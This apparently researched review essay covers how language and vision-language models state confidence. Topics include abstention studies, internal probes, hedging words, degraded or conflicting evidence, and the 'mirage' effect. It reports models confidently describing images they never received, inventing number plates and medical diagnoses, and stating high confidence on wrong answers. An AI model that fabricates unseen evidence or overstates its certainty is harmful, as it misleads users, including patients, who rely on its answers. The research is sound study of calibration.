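In the answer phase of Kumaran's version, a model answers a question. In a separate prompt, it sees the question and its answer and states how likely the answer is to be right, either as a number or by choosing one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Abstaining doesn't come up in either prompt. In the decision phase, the model sees the question and its answer again, but not its stated confidence. It can either commit, so that a fictitious user will see the answer, or abstain, so that the user will see "I don't know". The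 prompt includes an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B did this without reasoning. They answered SimpleQA questions, which Kumaran had turned into multiple choice with four options, and science questions from MMLU-Pro with ten options. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode) answered questions from the same two sets, from the hard tier of the graduate-level set SuperGPQA, and from Humanity's Last Exam, where they wrote their own answers.

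Kumaran then compared how well stated confidence predicted the decision with how well it predicted correctness:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model committed to had higher confidence than one it abstained on. These are the results on SimpleQA for the four models without reasoning, with confidence stated as a label:

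| | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: abstention | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's confidence labels had almost no relation to whether it was right, but they predicted fairly well what it would do later. Across all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, the gap between how well labels predicted later behavior and how well they predicted correctness averaged 0.16. The gap was about as large in the reasoning models, and it persisted when Kumaran removed the cautionary wording from the prompt. For token probability, the average gap was close to zero.

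The models' decisions to answer or abstain were poor guides to whether their answers were right. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of its wrong SimpleQA answers but also on 65% of its right ones. For Gemma 4, the figures were 17% and 14%. GPT-4o's token probabilities predicted its decisions better than its stated confidence did. But stated confidence stands out because it predicts decisions much better than it predicts correctness.

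### Could it still be an estimate of correctness?

Confidence can predict a model's decisions better than its correctness even when it is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model reads 100 invoices. It states 80% confidence on 50 of them and gets 40 right, and states 60% on the other 50 and gets 30 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it commits whenever its confidence is above 70%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because many right and wrong answers share the same score. The gap is 0.38, more than twice the average Kumaran found.

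Kumaran therefore tests a rival account, in which stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below a threshold. The test uses token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence, because it was the best predictor of correctness in the models without reasoning. For each model and question set, Kumaran fitted a straight line:

$$\text{stated confidence} = a + b \times \text{token probability} + \varepsilon$$

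The residual *ε* is the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain. If answers with a token probability of 0.7 usually come with a stated confidence of 85%, an answer with the same token probability and a stated confidence of 95% has a residual of 10 points. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence also reflects a readiness to commit, these residuals should predict the decision but not correctness. Under the rival account, they are only noise and should predict neither.

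When models stated their confidence with labels, the residual (the part of stated confidence that token probability couldn't explain) predicted the decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. The size of the effect varied a lot. On SimpleQA, the residual kept 90% of the labels' power to predict decisions for Gemma 4, but only 17% for GPT-4o. Kumaran also removed from token probability whatever stated confidence could explain, and the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

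This rules out noise that affects only the stated number, because the model did not see that number when it decided. It doesn't rule out a lasting error in the model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model overestimated how well it reads one supplier's handwriting, it would state high confidence on that supplier's invoices and also commit to them, even where its token probabilities were low. The residual would then predict the model's decisions but not its correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the stated confidence was an estimate of correctness. Suggestibility could produce such an error, since the model sees its own answer in the prompt both when it states its confidence and when it decides. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence, and claims only that the signal predicts later behaviour better than it predicts correctness. Under either account,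 the extra confidence doesn't give the clerk evidence that the total is right.

The test is less conclusive for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of thought. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could measure both, token probability near the end of the chain predicted correctness worse than stated confidence did. Removing token probability may therefore leave some evidence of correctness in the residual. When Kumaran also removed correctness itself, the residual still kept a median of 87% of its power to predict decisions.

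### Inside the model

Kumaran next used probes, which are simple classifiers, to make predictions from Gemma 4's internal activations. Right after the model answered, and before it received the decision prompt, a probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. So most of the information about the decision appeared along with the answer. Results for Gemma 3 were similar.

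Kumaran tested whether this state affects behaviour by steering, or adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. Kumaran first found a direction for stated confidence by taking the average activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracting the average for the 100 with the lowest. Kumaran then removed the part that this direction shared with a matching direction for token probability, and added the rest to the model's activations as it decided whether to answer 200 other questions. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The direction specific to token probability also changed the abstention rate, so the decision depends on more than the state behind stated confidence. The test covers only Gemma 4, because the two directions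 were too similar to separate in Gemma 3.

An earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model works out its confidence when the prompt asks for it, or does so while answering and looks up the result later. The experiments mainly use Gemma 3 27B and a prompt that contains a question, an answer, a line break and, further on, a request for a confidence label. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

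Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the stated confidence, and its effect peaked in earlier layers than the effect of steering where the model states the label. When the researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the answer, its stated confidence dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of the confidence back. The researchers also replaced the line-break activations in a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one. This lowered the stated confidence more than a swap between two high-confidence questions did. The line break therefore holds information about confidence and not just about the answer. Because restoring it recovered only part of the confidence, the model probably has other routes to its stated confidence as well.

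They also found that the stored signal explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probability does not, and concluded that the model carries out a "sophisticated self-evaluation". Kumaran's later results make that conclusion less reassuring, because the part of stated confidence that token probability does not explain predicted what the model would do, but in the models without reasoning it did not predict whether the answer was right.

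Models contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over repeated samples. Its predictions were well calibrated, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. The direction in the activations that tracked accuracy was nearly at right angles to the one that tracked stated confidence, and steering along the stated-confidence direction changed the number the model gave. The stated number can therefore rise without any change in the accuracy signal, although the two may still be related, since activations can shift along both directions from one question to the next. In Cacioli's test of Gemma 3 4B, probes reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84 on trivia questions, compared with 0.55 for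 stated confidence on the same questions.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces the number a model states as its confidence to a circuit, a group of components within the model. The circuit produces the number from the answer the model has committed to, and is largely insensitive to whether that answer is correct. Part of the evidence comes from replacing wrong answers with right ones in Qwen2.5-3B. However, a model that small may have lacked the information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, in which case its stated confidence could hardly have risen when the answers were replaced.

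### Do hedges mean anything consistent?

Words could still be informative if each model used them in its own consistent way. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its intrinsic confidence was about 0.8, users could learn what it meant, even though people normally take "perhaps" to express more doubt than that. Liu and Cohan looked for such private meanings in 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each marker *E*, they averaged the intrinsic confidence of the *S* sentences in which a model used it:

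$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \text{conf}(s)$$

These averages were fairly stable within one set of questions, differing from the intrinsic confidence of new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, they were off by 0.12 to 0.29. A marker also tended to go with higher intrinsic confidence on sets where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.6 or higher for eight of the 13 models. "Probably" may therefore indicate more confidence on a batch of easy invoices than on a batch of hard ones.

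The averages for different markers also lay close together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, their standard deviation was 8% of their mean. If the mean were 0.8, markers would typically fall within about 0.06 of it, although intrinsic confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across question sets, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, whether the model hedged is much more informative than whether it chose "probably" or "possibly".

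Faithfulness scores, which are based on how people interpret the words, are also low. *MetaFaith* (2025) found cMFG scores close to or below 0.5 when the prompt did not mention uncertainty. Asking models to express uncertainty raised the scores by up to 0.2, whatever the wording of the request. That brought them to roughly 0.7 at most, still below the 0.75 that a model would score by sounding 50% sure of everything. In that study, the correlation between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence stayed weak under every prompt. The two main reasoning models in Gani and colleagues' study did better, averaging 0.73 to 0.78 on the revised score, when the researchers measured intrinsic confidence from token probabilities or internal activations instead of repeated samples. But training a model to reason did not by itself make it more faithful.

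Liu and Cohan also tried telling the model in its prompt that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. Earlier work had found that this makes wording more faithful by human standards. In the four models they tested, it moved the markers' average confidence levels even closer together. Faithfulness scores can therefore improve without sharper distinctions between hedges.

### A weak self-assessment or a readiness to commit

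Good evidence supports treating stated confidence as a weak but usable self-assessment. It usually predicts correctness better than chance, simple relabelling removes most of its calibration error, and the best models in *ConfidenceBench* have respectable Brier scores. *Certainty robustness* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to express more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, though Llama-4-Scout did not. Kumaran agrees that stated confidence contains some information about correctness.

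The evidence that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit comes mainly from Kumaran's residuals and from activations that predict a decision before the model has to make it. This evidence is strongest for models that answer without reasoning, and it covers none of the GPT-5 or Claude models. It also concerns only commitment to answers that nobody has challenged, and high confidence doesn't mean that a model will defend its answer against an objection. In *Certainty robustness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely prone to give up its answers when a user contradicted it, even though it expressed more confidence in the correct ones.

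The two positions differ mostly on whether the part of stated confidence that does not track correctness is a mistaken estimate or a separate signal of what the model will do. The difference matters to developers because asking the question differently might improve a mistaken estimate, whereas Kumaran suggests that training may have to target the internal state that produces both the confidence and the decision. In either case, stated confidence is a weak signal for a clerk who sees only text.

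Kumaran's results also apply to a safeguard the company might try, letting the model choose which totals to withhold. The totals it submits would tend to have high stated confidence. This agreement is weak evidence that a total is right, because the confidence and the decision to submit come largely from the same internal state, but the clerk could take it as a second reason to trust the total. The same caution applies to AI judges. Hsiao found that the verdicts of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of earlier models, but verdicts can be consistent in this way and still be wrong.

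## Confidence when the evidence is degraded or contradictory

Most of the experiments described so far gave models clean inputs. In practice, inputs include blurry scans, videos with missing frames, prompts with typos and documents that contradict each other. These flaws often lower a model's accuracy more than its confidence, and sometimes they raise its confidence.

### How far confidence should fall

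Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right size for the change. Suppose the smudged digit can only be a 3 or an 8, and both are equally likely before anyone looks at the scan. The odds afterwards are:

$$\frac{P(8 \mid \text{scan})}{P(3 \mid \text{scan})} = \frac{P(\text{scan} \mid 8)}{P(\text{scan} \mid 3)} \times \frac{P(8)}{P(3)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. It compares how likely the marks on the scan would be if the digit were an 8 with how likely they would be if it were a 3. Suppose the marks on a sharp scan are 19 times as likely if the digit is an 8 as if it is a 3. The odds move from 1:1 to 19:1, so the model should be 95% confident in $1,480. On a blurred scan, the marks might be only 1.5 times as likely if the digit is an 8. The odds then move to 1.5:1, so the model's confidence should be 60%.

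Now add a payment reminder from the supplier that gives the total as $1,430. Such reminders are sometimes wrong, so suppose a reminder for $1,430 is four times as likely if that total is right as it is if $1,480 is right. If errors in the two documents are unrelated, one divides the odds in favour of the 8 by four:

| Scan | Bayes factor (8 over 3) | Best answer from the scan alone | Best answer with the reminder |
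|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 19 | $1,480 (95%) | $1,480 (83%) |
| Blurred | 1.5 | $1,480 (60%) | $1,430 (73%) |
| Unreadable | 1 | a tie (50% each) | $1,430 (80%) |

The reminder should lower the model's confidence when the scan is sharp and change its answer when the scan is blurred. An unreadable scan should make no difference, leaving the model as confident as it would be with the reminder alone.

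Confidence in the best answer can also rightly rise as a scan gets worse. In the last column, it rises from 73% to 80% because the faint hint of an 8 no longer counts against the reminder. Muhamath's violation rate counts every rise in confidence as an error, so it can overstate the problem when a model has other information to use.

### Corrupted images

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested three leading models of the time, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They added random noise, blur or compression to photographs at five levels of severity and asked each model for an answer and a confidence percentage. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With some noise added, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

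On 36 everyday photos, corrupting the images lowered accuracy slightly while confidence stayed roughly level. On 29 harder questions about scenes in Japan, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for every model and every kind of corruption. Confidence sometimes fell. Claude first named a bridge in Kyoto from a photo, then placed the scene at Lake Como in Italy as the photo became more blurred. Its confidence dropped, but never below 60%.

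The models were also more likely to recognise heavy blur and decline to answer than they were with noise, and they sometimes mistook a noisy photo for a pointillist painting. GPT-4 Vision declined most often on the harder questions and had the lowest ECE. A refusal is better for a clerk than a confident wrong total, but the scores exclude refusals, which somewhat favours GPT-4 Vision in this comparison. The image sets are also too small to rank the three models precisely.

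These researchers had no access to the models' token probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, used two small open models, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, so that both token probabilities and stated confidence were available. Each model saw 100 photos of food and chose among four names for each dish. Ferdous showed every photo clean and with six kinds of damage (compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilt and loss of resolution) at three strengths each. This produced 3,800 predictions, but only the 1,900 from Qwen2-VL included a stated confidence. SmolVLM gave a number in only one of 15 trial runs.

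Qwen2-VL named 99% of the dishes correctly in clean photos and at least 87% in every other condition except severe low light, which cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. In that condition, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all conditions, including 0.87 in severe low light.

Token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, except in severe low light. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.99 in the other conditions, while that of stated confidence was mostly close to 0.5. Some of these figures are less reliable, because where Qwen2-VL got 99 of 100 photos right, the AUROC depends on where a single wrong answer falls in the ranking. The conditions with more errors are better evidence, and they show the same pattern. With the strongest loss of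 resolution, the model made eight errors, and token probability had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.50 for stated confidence. In severe low light, where it made 78 errors, both signals were weak, at 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence.

Ferdous also tried to correct the stated confidence with temperature scaling, which raises the odds to a fixed power. On clean photos, Qwen2-VL typically stated 90% and was right 99% of the time, so the correction had to raise its confidence. The best setting squared the odds, turning 9:1 into 81:1, or about 99%. This cut the ECE on clean photos from 0.090 to 0.002. But it also raised confidence on dark photos, where the model was usually wrong, and the ECE there rose from 0.65 to 0.76. A correction fitted to good scans can thus make confidence on bad scans more misleading.

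The result comes from two models of about 2 billion parameters, tested on one set of photos with about 100 photos per condition. Ferdous used one prompt template per model, and the template for Qwen2-VL included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may be partly why the model stayed near 90.

### Missing video frames

Removing frames from a video takes away information without making the remaining frames look damaged. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips, first from about 18 frames and then from 6. Its average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. From this small drop, the paper concludes that the model does not recognise when its evidence has become insufficient.

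The accuracy figures do not support such a strong conclusion. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, from 76% to 73%, so a drop in confidence of about 3 points was close to the right size. The error rate also held steady under a fixed confidence threshold. When the system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.71, about 9% of the accepted answers were wrong with both 18 and 6 frames, although the share of answers it accepted fell from 64% to 54%.

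A harder test took all six frames from either the first or second half of the clip, so the model could not see what happened in the other half. Accuracy and stated confidence both fell by about 2 points. The threshold failed for one type of question, those about what is visible in the scene. The system accepted 81% of answers to these questions with either number of frames, but the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 93% to 86%. With 100 questions of each type, this difference could be due to chance.

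Token probability looks worse in the video study than in the food photos. Its average rose slightly when the frames were cut, from 0.870 to 0.876. The two results are compatible because Ferdous measured whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones among photos with the same damage, whereas the video study measured whether confidence fell as the evidence got worse. Ferdous's token probabilities also responded poorly to worse evidence. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's average fell by only 0.06 while its accuracy fell by 0.77.

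Losing frames also should not have changed token probability much. Token probability came from a separate prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer, and with that prompt the missing frames lowered accuracy by just 1 point. The half-clip test is more informative because accuracy fell further, by 5 points when the model saw only the first half and by 4 when it saw only the second, while the average token probability changed by 0.01 or less.

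### Typing errors in a prompt

Damaged text can be harder to notice than a dark photo because it may still make sense. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) studies this mainly in diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, beginning with the positions where their probabilities are highest, instead of writing from left to right. The paper measures confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities that an answer's tokens had when the model filled them in, so the results concern token probability and not stated confidence.

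LLaDA, a language model, attempted 400 school mathematics problems, first clean and then with some neighbouring characters swapped. Accuracy fell from 56% to 37%, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.58. Yet a probe of LLaDA's internal activations could tell the corrupted prompts from the clean ones almost perfectly, so the model contained information about the corruption that hardly affected its confidence.

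Yadav and colleagues propose that the model silently repairs the prompt into a coherent problem, solves that problem, and is confident in the solution. Suppose two swapped digits turn "48 invoices" into "84 invoices". The new problem still makes sense, and a model can solve it correctly with near certainty, but the answer is wrong for the problem the user meant to pose.

To test this, Yadav and colleagues asked the model and LLaMA 3 8B, a standard language model, to rewrite each corrupted problem they had answered wrongly and then solve their own clean version. On high-confidence errors, the two models had almost identical results. They restored about 70% of the original numbers, reached the right answer 23% of the time, and repeated their earlier wrong answer 27% of the time. According to the researchers, both models repair the prompt, but only the standard model's confidence indicates that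 the prompt needed repair.

This evidence is weak. If silent repair caused most of the errors, solving the repaired problem should usually give the same wrong answer, but it did only about a quarter of the time. The difference in confidence is also small. LLaMA averaged 0.887 on wrong answers and 0.901 on right ones, compared with 0.983 and 0.986 for LLaDA. Typing errors did not harm the ranking of answers more in diffusion models, either. LLaMA's AUROC fell the most of the four models tested, from 0.74 to 0.63, although it remained the highest.

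Temperature scaling, this time fitted to corrupted prompts, cut LLaDA's ECE from 0.61 to 0.13 but, like the relabelling of invoice scores, left the AUROC unchanged at 0.58. Sampling additional answers and checking whether they agreed with the first raised the AUROC to 0.71 with one additional answer and 0.84 with ten. A user who suspects that a prompt contains errors can therefore learn a good deal about whether the answer is right by asking again, even when the model's own probabilities are all close to 1.

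### An image and a text that disagree

The reminder for $1,430 posed a different problem from a bad scan alone, because the model had to weigh one source against another. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They blurred the images to six degrees and replaced between none and all of the words in the passages with random ones, testing every combination. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers.

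The models' preferences shifted smoothly towards whichever source was in better condition. The shift was steepest for scanned documents. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, preferred the image's answer when the scan was clear but the passage's answer when the scan was slightly blurred. This makes sense because blur makes small print unreadable before it makes a large object unrecognizable.

To find out how the models combined the two sources, Barua and colleagues used the same rule as in the invoice example, with two changes. They took logarithms, so that Bayes factors add instead of multiplying, and they gave each source a weight:

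$$s = \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V + \pi_0$$

Here *s* is the log odds of the passage's answer over the image's answer, and π₀ is the model's preference when it sees only the question. The log Bayes factors for the text and the image are *e*<sub>T</sub> and *e*<sub>V</sub>, which the researchers estimated by showing the model one source at a time. If both weights *β* equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for two independent sources.

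The researchers fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict the cases where both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. With both weights fixed at 1, it explained only 48% to 72%. A rule that follows the source with the stronger evidence did even worse. The weights fitted for blur and random words also worked for other kinds of damage, such as blacking out parts of the image.

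These models weigh reliability sensibly, though with a bias. Two of them gave text only about 55% to 70% of the weight they gave images. They could still follow the text, because a passage that states the answer outright is stronger evidence than an image the model has to interpret.

Barua and colleagues measured which of two given answers a model chose, not its stated confidence. A model could switch from $1,480 to $1,430 at exactly the right degree of blur and still state 90% confidence both times. Their results also look very different from Ferdous's, where token probabilities stayed nearly constant in dark photos. This may be partly because Ferdous averaged over every token in the name of a dish. If a model gives the first token a probability of 0.4 and the next three probabilities near 1, the average is about 0.85. The average can therefore stay high even when the model gave two dishes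 similar probabilities.

### Retrieved documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the passages they find into the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can return passages that are wrong or beside the point. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, sort passages into four types:

- Gold passages support the correct answer.
- Counterfactual passages support a wrong answer.
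- Relevant passages are on the topic but do not contain the answer.
- Irrelevant passages have nothing to do with the question.

Researchers tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the models were given passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, the average expected calibration error (ECE) of their stated confidence was above 0.4 for every model. To find the cause, the researchers gave the models a gold passage either alone or with two passages of one other type.

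Counterfactual passages hurt calibration the most. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.09 with the gold passage alone, and between 0.45 and 0.53 when two counterfactual passages were added. Its average confidence hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from more wrong answers. Passage order also mattered. The AUROC was 0.60 with the gold passage last. With it first, the AUROC was 0.43, which means wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones.

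Irrelevant passages made the models more confident. By Bayes' rule, these passages, like the unreadable scan, should have had no effect. Adding two irrelevant passages raised Llama's ECE from 0.09 to 0.16 and lowered its AUROC from 0.68 to about 0.55. A version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same ECE with and without them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mere quantity of text gives models false certainty.

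They propose three rules for how a model should behave:

1. If the passages contradict each other, the model should answer from its own knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without any passages.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, they should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
3. If no passage helps, the model should again rely on its own knowledge.

The second and third rules follow from Bayes' rule, since a passage with a Bayes factor of 1 should not change the model's confidence. The first is right only when the contradictory passages are about equally strong and cancel out. If the sharp scan shows $1,480 and the less reliable reminder shows $1,430, the two together support 83% confidence in $1,480. A model that followed the first rule would ignore both documents and return to 50%, avoiding overconfidence but discarding good evidence.

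To teach the rules, Liu and colleagues had each model answer every training question 16 times, judging the usefulness of each passage before it gave an answer and a confidence level. They kept responses that judged the passages correctly, applied the rules, and stated a confidence close to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. This left about 2,000 examples per model for fine-tuning. The table compares the models before and after, averaged over four sets of questions with a mixture of passage types:

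| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

In one case, three passages each gave a different home planet for a character in *The Simpsons*. Before training, Llama picked a wrong planet with 80% confidence. After training, it pointed out the contradiction and stated 10% confidence.

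The reasoning about passages seems to matter, because training only on the final answers and confidence levels improved the ECE for Llama and Qwen2.5 but worsened it for both DeepSeek models. Putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered the ECE of all four models, but it lowered the AUROC of three. The training also carried over from artificial passages to real search results, where it cut the average ECE by 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the search method. But it reduced Llama's accuracy by about 5%, and an ECE of around 0.3 is still poor, so an overseer could not take these models' percentages literally even after training.

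### Replacing evidence or adding to it

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, seem to contradict the finding about irrelevant passages. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence, and irrelevant evidence lowered stated confidence in five out of six cases. These are the results for GPT-4o on 200 science questions and 200 school mathematics problems, where the supporting evidence was a worked solution:

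| Evidence in the prompt | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Mathematics: confidence | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Supporting | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Half of the supporting sentences | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Supporting plus contradictory | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Irrelevant only | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Conflicting only | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

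The two experiments used irrelevant text differently. Liu and colleagues added it to a passage that contained the answer, and compared the result with that passage alone. Kim and colleagues replaced the supporting evidence with it, so that nothing in the prompt contained the answer, and compared the result with giving no evidence. The same model could easily become less confident when it finds no answer in the text and more confident when extra text surrounds an answer it has found. The experiments also used different models, so their designs may not fully explain the difference in results. By Bayes' rule, confidence should not have changed in either experiment.

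That standard assumes that the model can ignore irrelevant text, and GPT-3.5 could not. Its accuracy on science questions fell from 67% to 53% when it received an irrelevant passage, and its confidence fell by the same 14 points. The lower confidence was a useful signal because the passage did make its answers worse. Text from a completely different subject distracted the models less than text from the same field did, and it also changed their confidence less.

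In both studies, models remained highly confident when given contradictory evidence, but their accuracy differed. Kim and colleagues kept all of the supporting sentences and added negated versions of half of them. GPT-4o still answered 91% of the science questions correctly, so its high confidence was mostly justified. In the other study, models saw two passages supporting wrong answers and one supporting the right answer, and they often chose wrongly. High confidence despite contradictory evidence is therefore a problem mainly when the contradiction misleads the model, and a user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it has.

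Missing evidence also lowered confidence too little. When Kim and colleagues removed about half of the supporting sentences from the mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 20 points and its confidence by 3.

In a separate test, all of the evidence contained the right answer, but some of it looked more trustworthy because, for example, it came from a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, or from an experiment instead of a witness. Stated confidence was appropriately higher with the more trustworthy evidence. But answers based on reputable sources or detailed evidence were no more accurate, and in several comparisons they were less accurate. Similarly, an official-looking letterhead might make a model more confident about a total without making it more likely to read the digits correctly.

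### When confidence falls

In text, confidence fell most clearly when the prompt contained nothing to support an answer. It fell too little when part of the evidence was missing, and hardly at all when the prompt contained an answer that other passages contradicted. A model given an invoice with a legible but outdated total may therefore be more confident than one given an invoice with no total, even though the outdated total is more likely to lead to a wrong payment.

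Images only partly fit this pattern. Heavy blur led some models to decline to answer or lower their confidence, but in near-darkness Qwen2-VL remained about 87% confident even though it could do no better than guess. The small models tested in thick fog behaved similarly. Ferdous's format may have contributed, because the model had to choose one of four dishes.

None of these experiments includes the leading models of 2026. The newest proprietary models tested are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and most of the others are small open models. Behaviour can change considerably between generations. When Kim and colleagues replaced the worked solutions in the mathematics problems with wrong ones, GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell to 2%, whereas GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly.

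Recent models are better calibrated on clean questions, but they may still be poorly calibrated on degraded inputs. Qwen2-VL was also well calibrated until the lighting dimmed. A stronger model can probably read many blurred digits that a small one cannot, so the company's test with blurred invoices will reveal little unless some of the scans are bad enough to make the model fail.

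## Confidence when the evidence is missing

Sometimes the evidence never reaches the model. An upload fails, a tool returns an error, or someone forgets to attach the file. Suppose a company's software drops a scanned invoice and sends the model only the question "What is the total on this invoice?" The model should respond that the invoice is missing. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often answer such questions anyway, without expressing doubt.

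### The mirage effect

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model never received, without expressing doubt or stating that it assumes an image. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to material it does have.

Their main test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to birds, number plates and circuit diagrams. Each question asks about an image that isn't provided. The researchers sent the questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants through developer interfaces. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, meant to keep models from inventing it, instead raised the rate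 to between 90% and 100% for most models.

The models invented precise details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

GPT-5 also served as the judge. It counted a reply as a mirage unless the reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. This test is looser than the definition because it also counts replies that draw on general knowledge without describing anything.

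In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any images. The model diagnosed a disease more often than it answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, though both of those were among the most common results. Melanoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so the test doesn't show how often the model would give a diagnosis without that claim. The diagnoses also varied from run to run, which a patient who read only one reply would not see.

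### Higher scores without the image than with a guess

A correct answer doesn't show that the model used an image, either. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 76% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, with images and 48% without them. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, it scored 62% with images and 44% without. Across four models and six benchmarks, accuracy without images averaged 70% to 80% of accuracy with them. Guessing explains part of this. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would score 50% by guessing at random, which is 62.5% of its original score. But guessing can't explain all of it. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark.

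They then told GPT-5.1 in the prompt that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess from its knowledge. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

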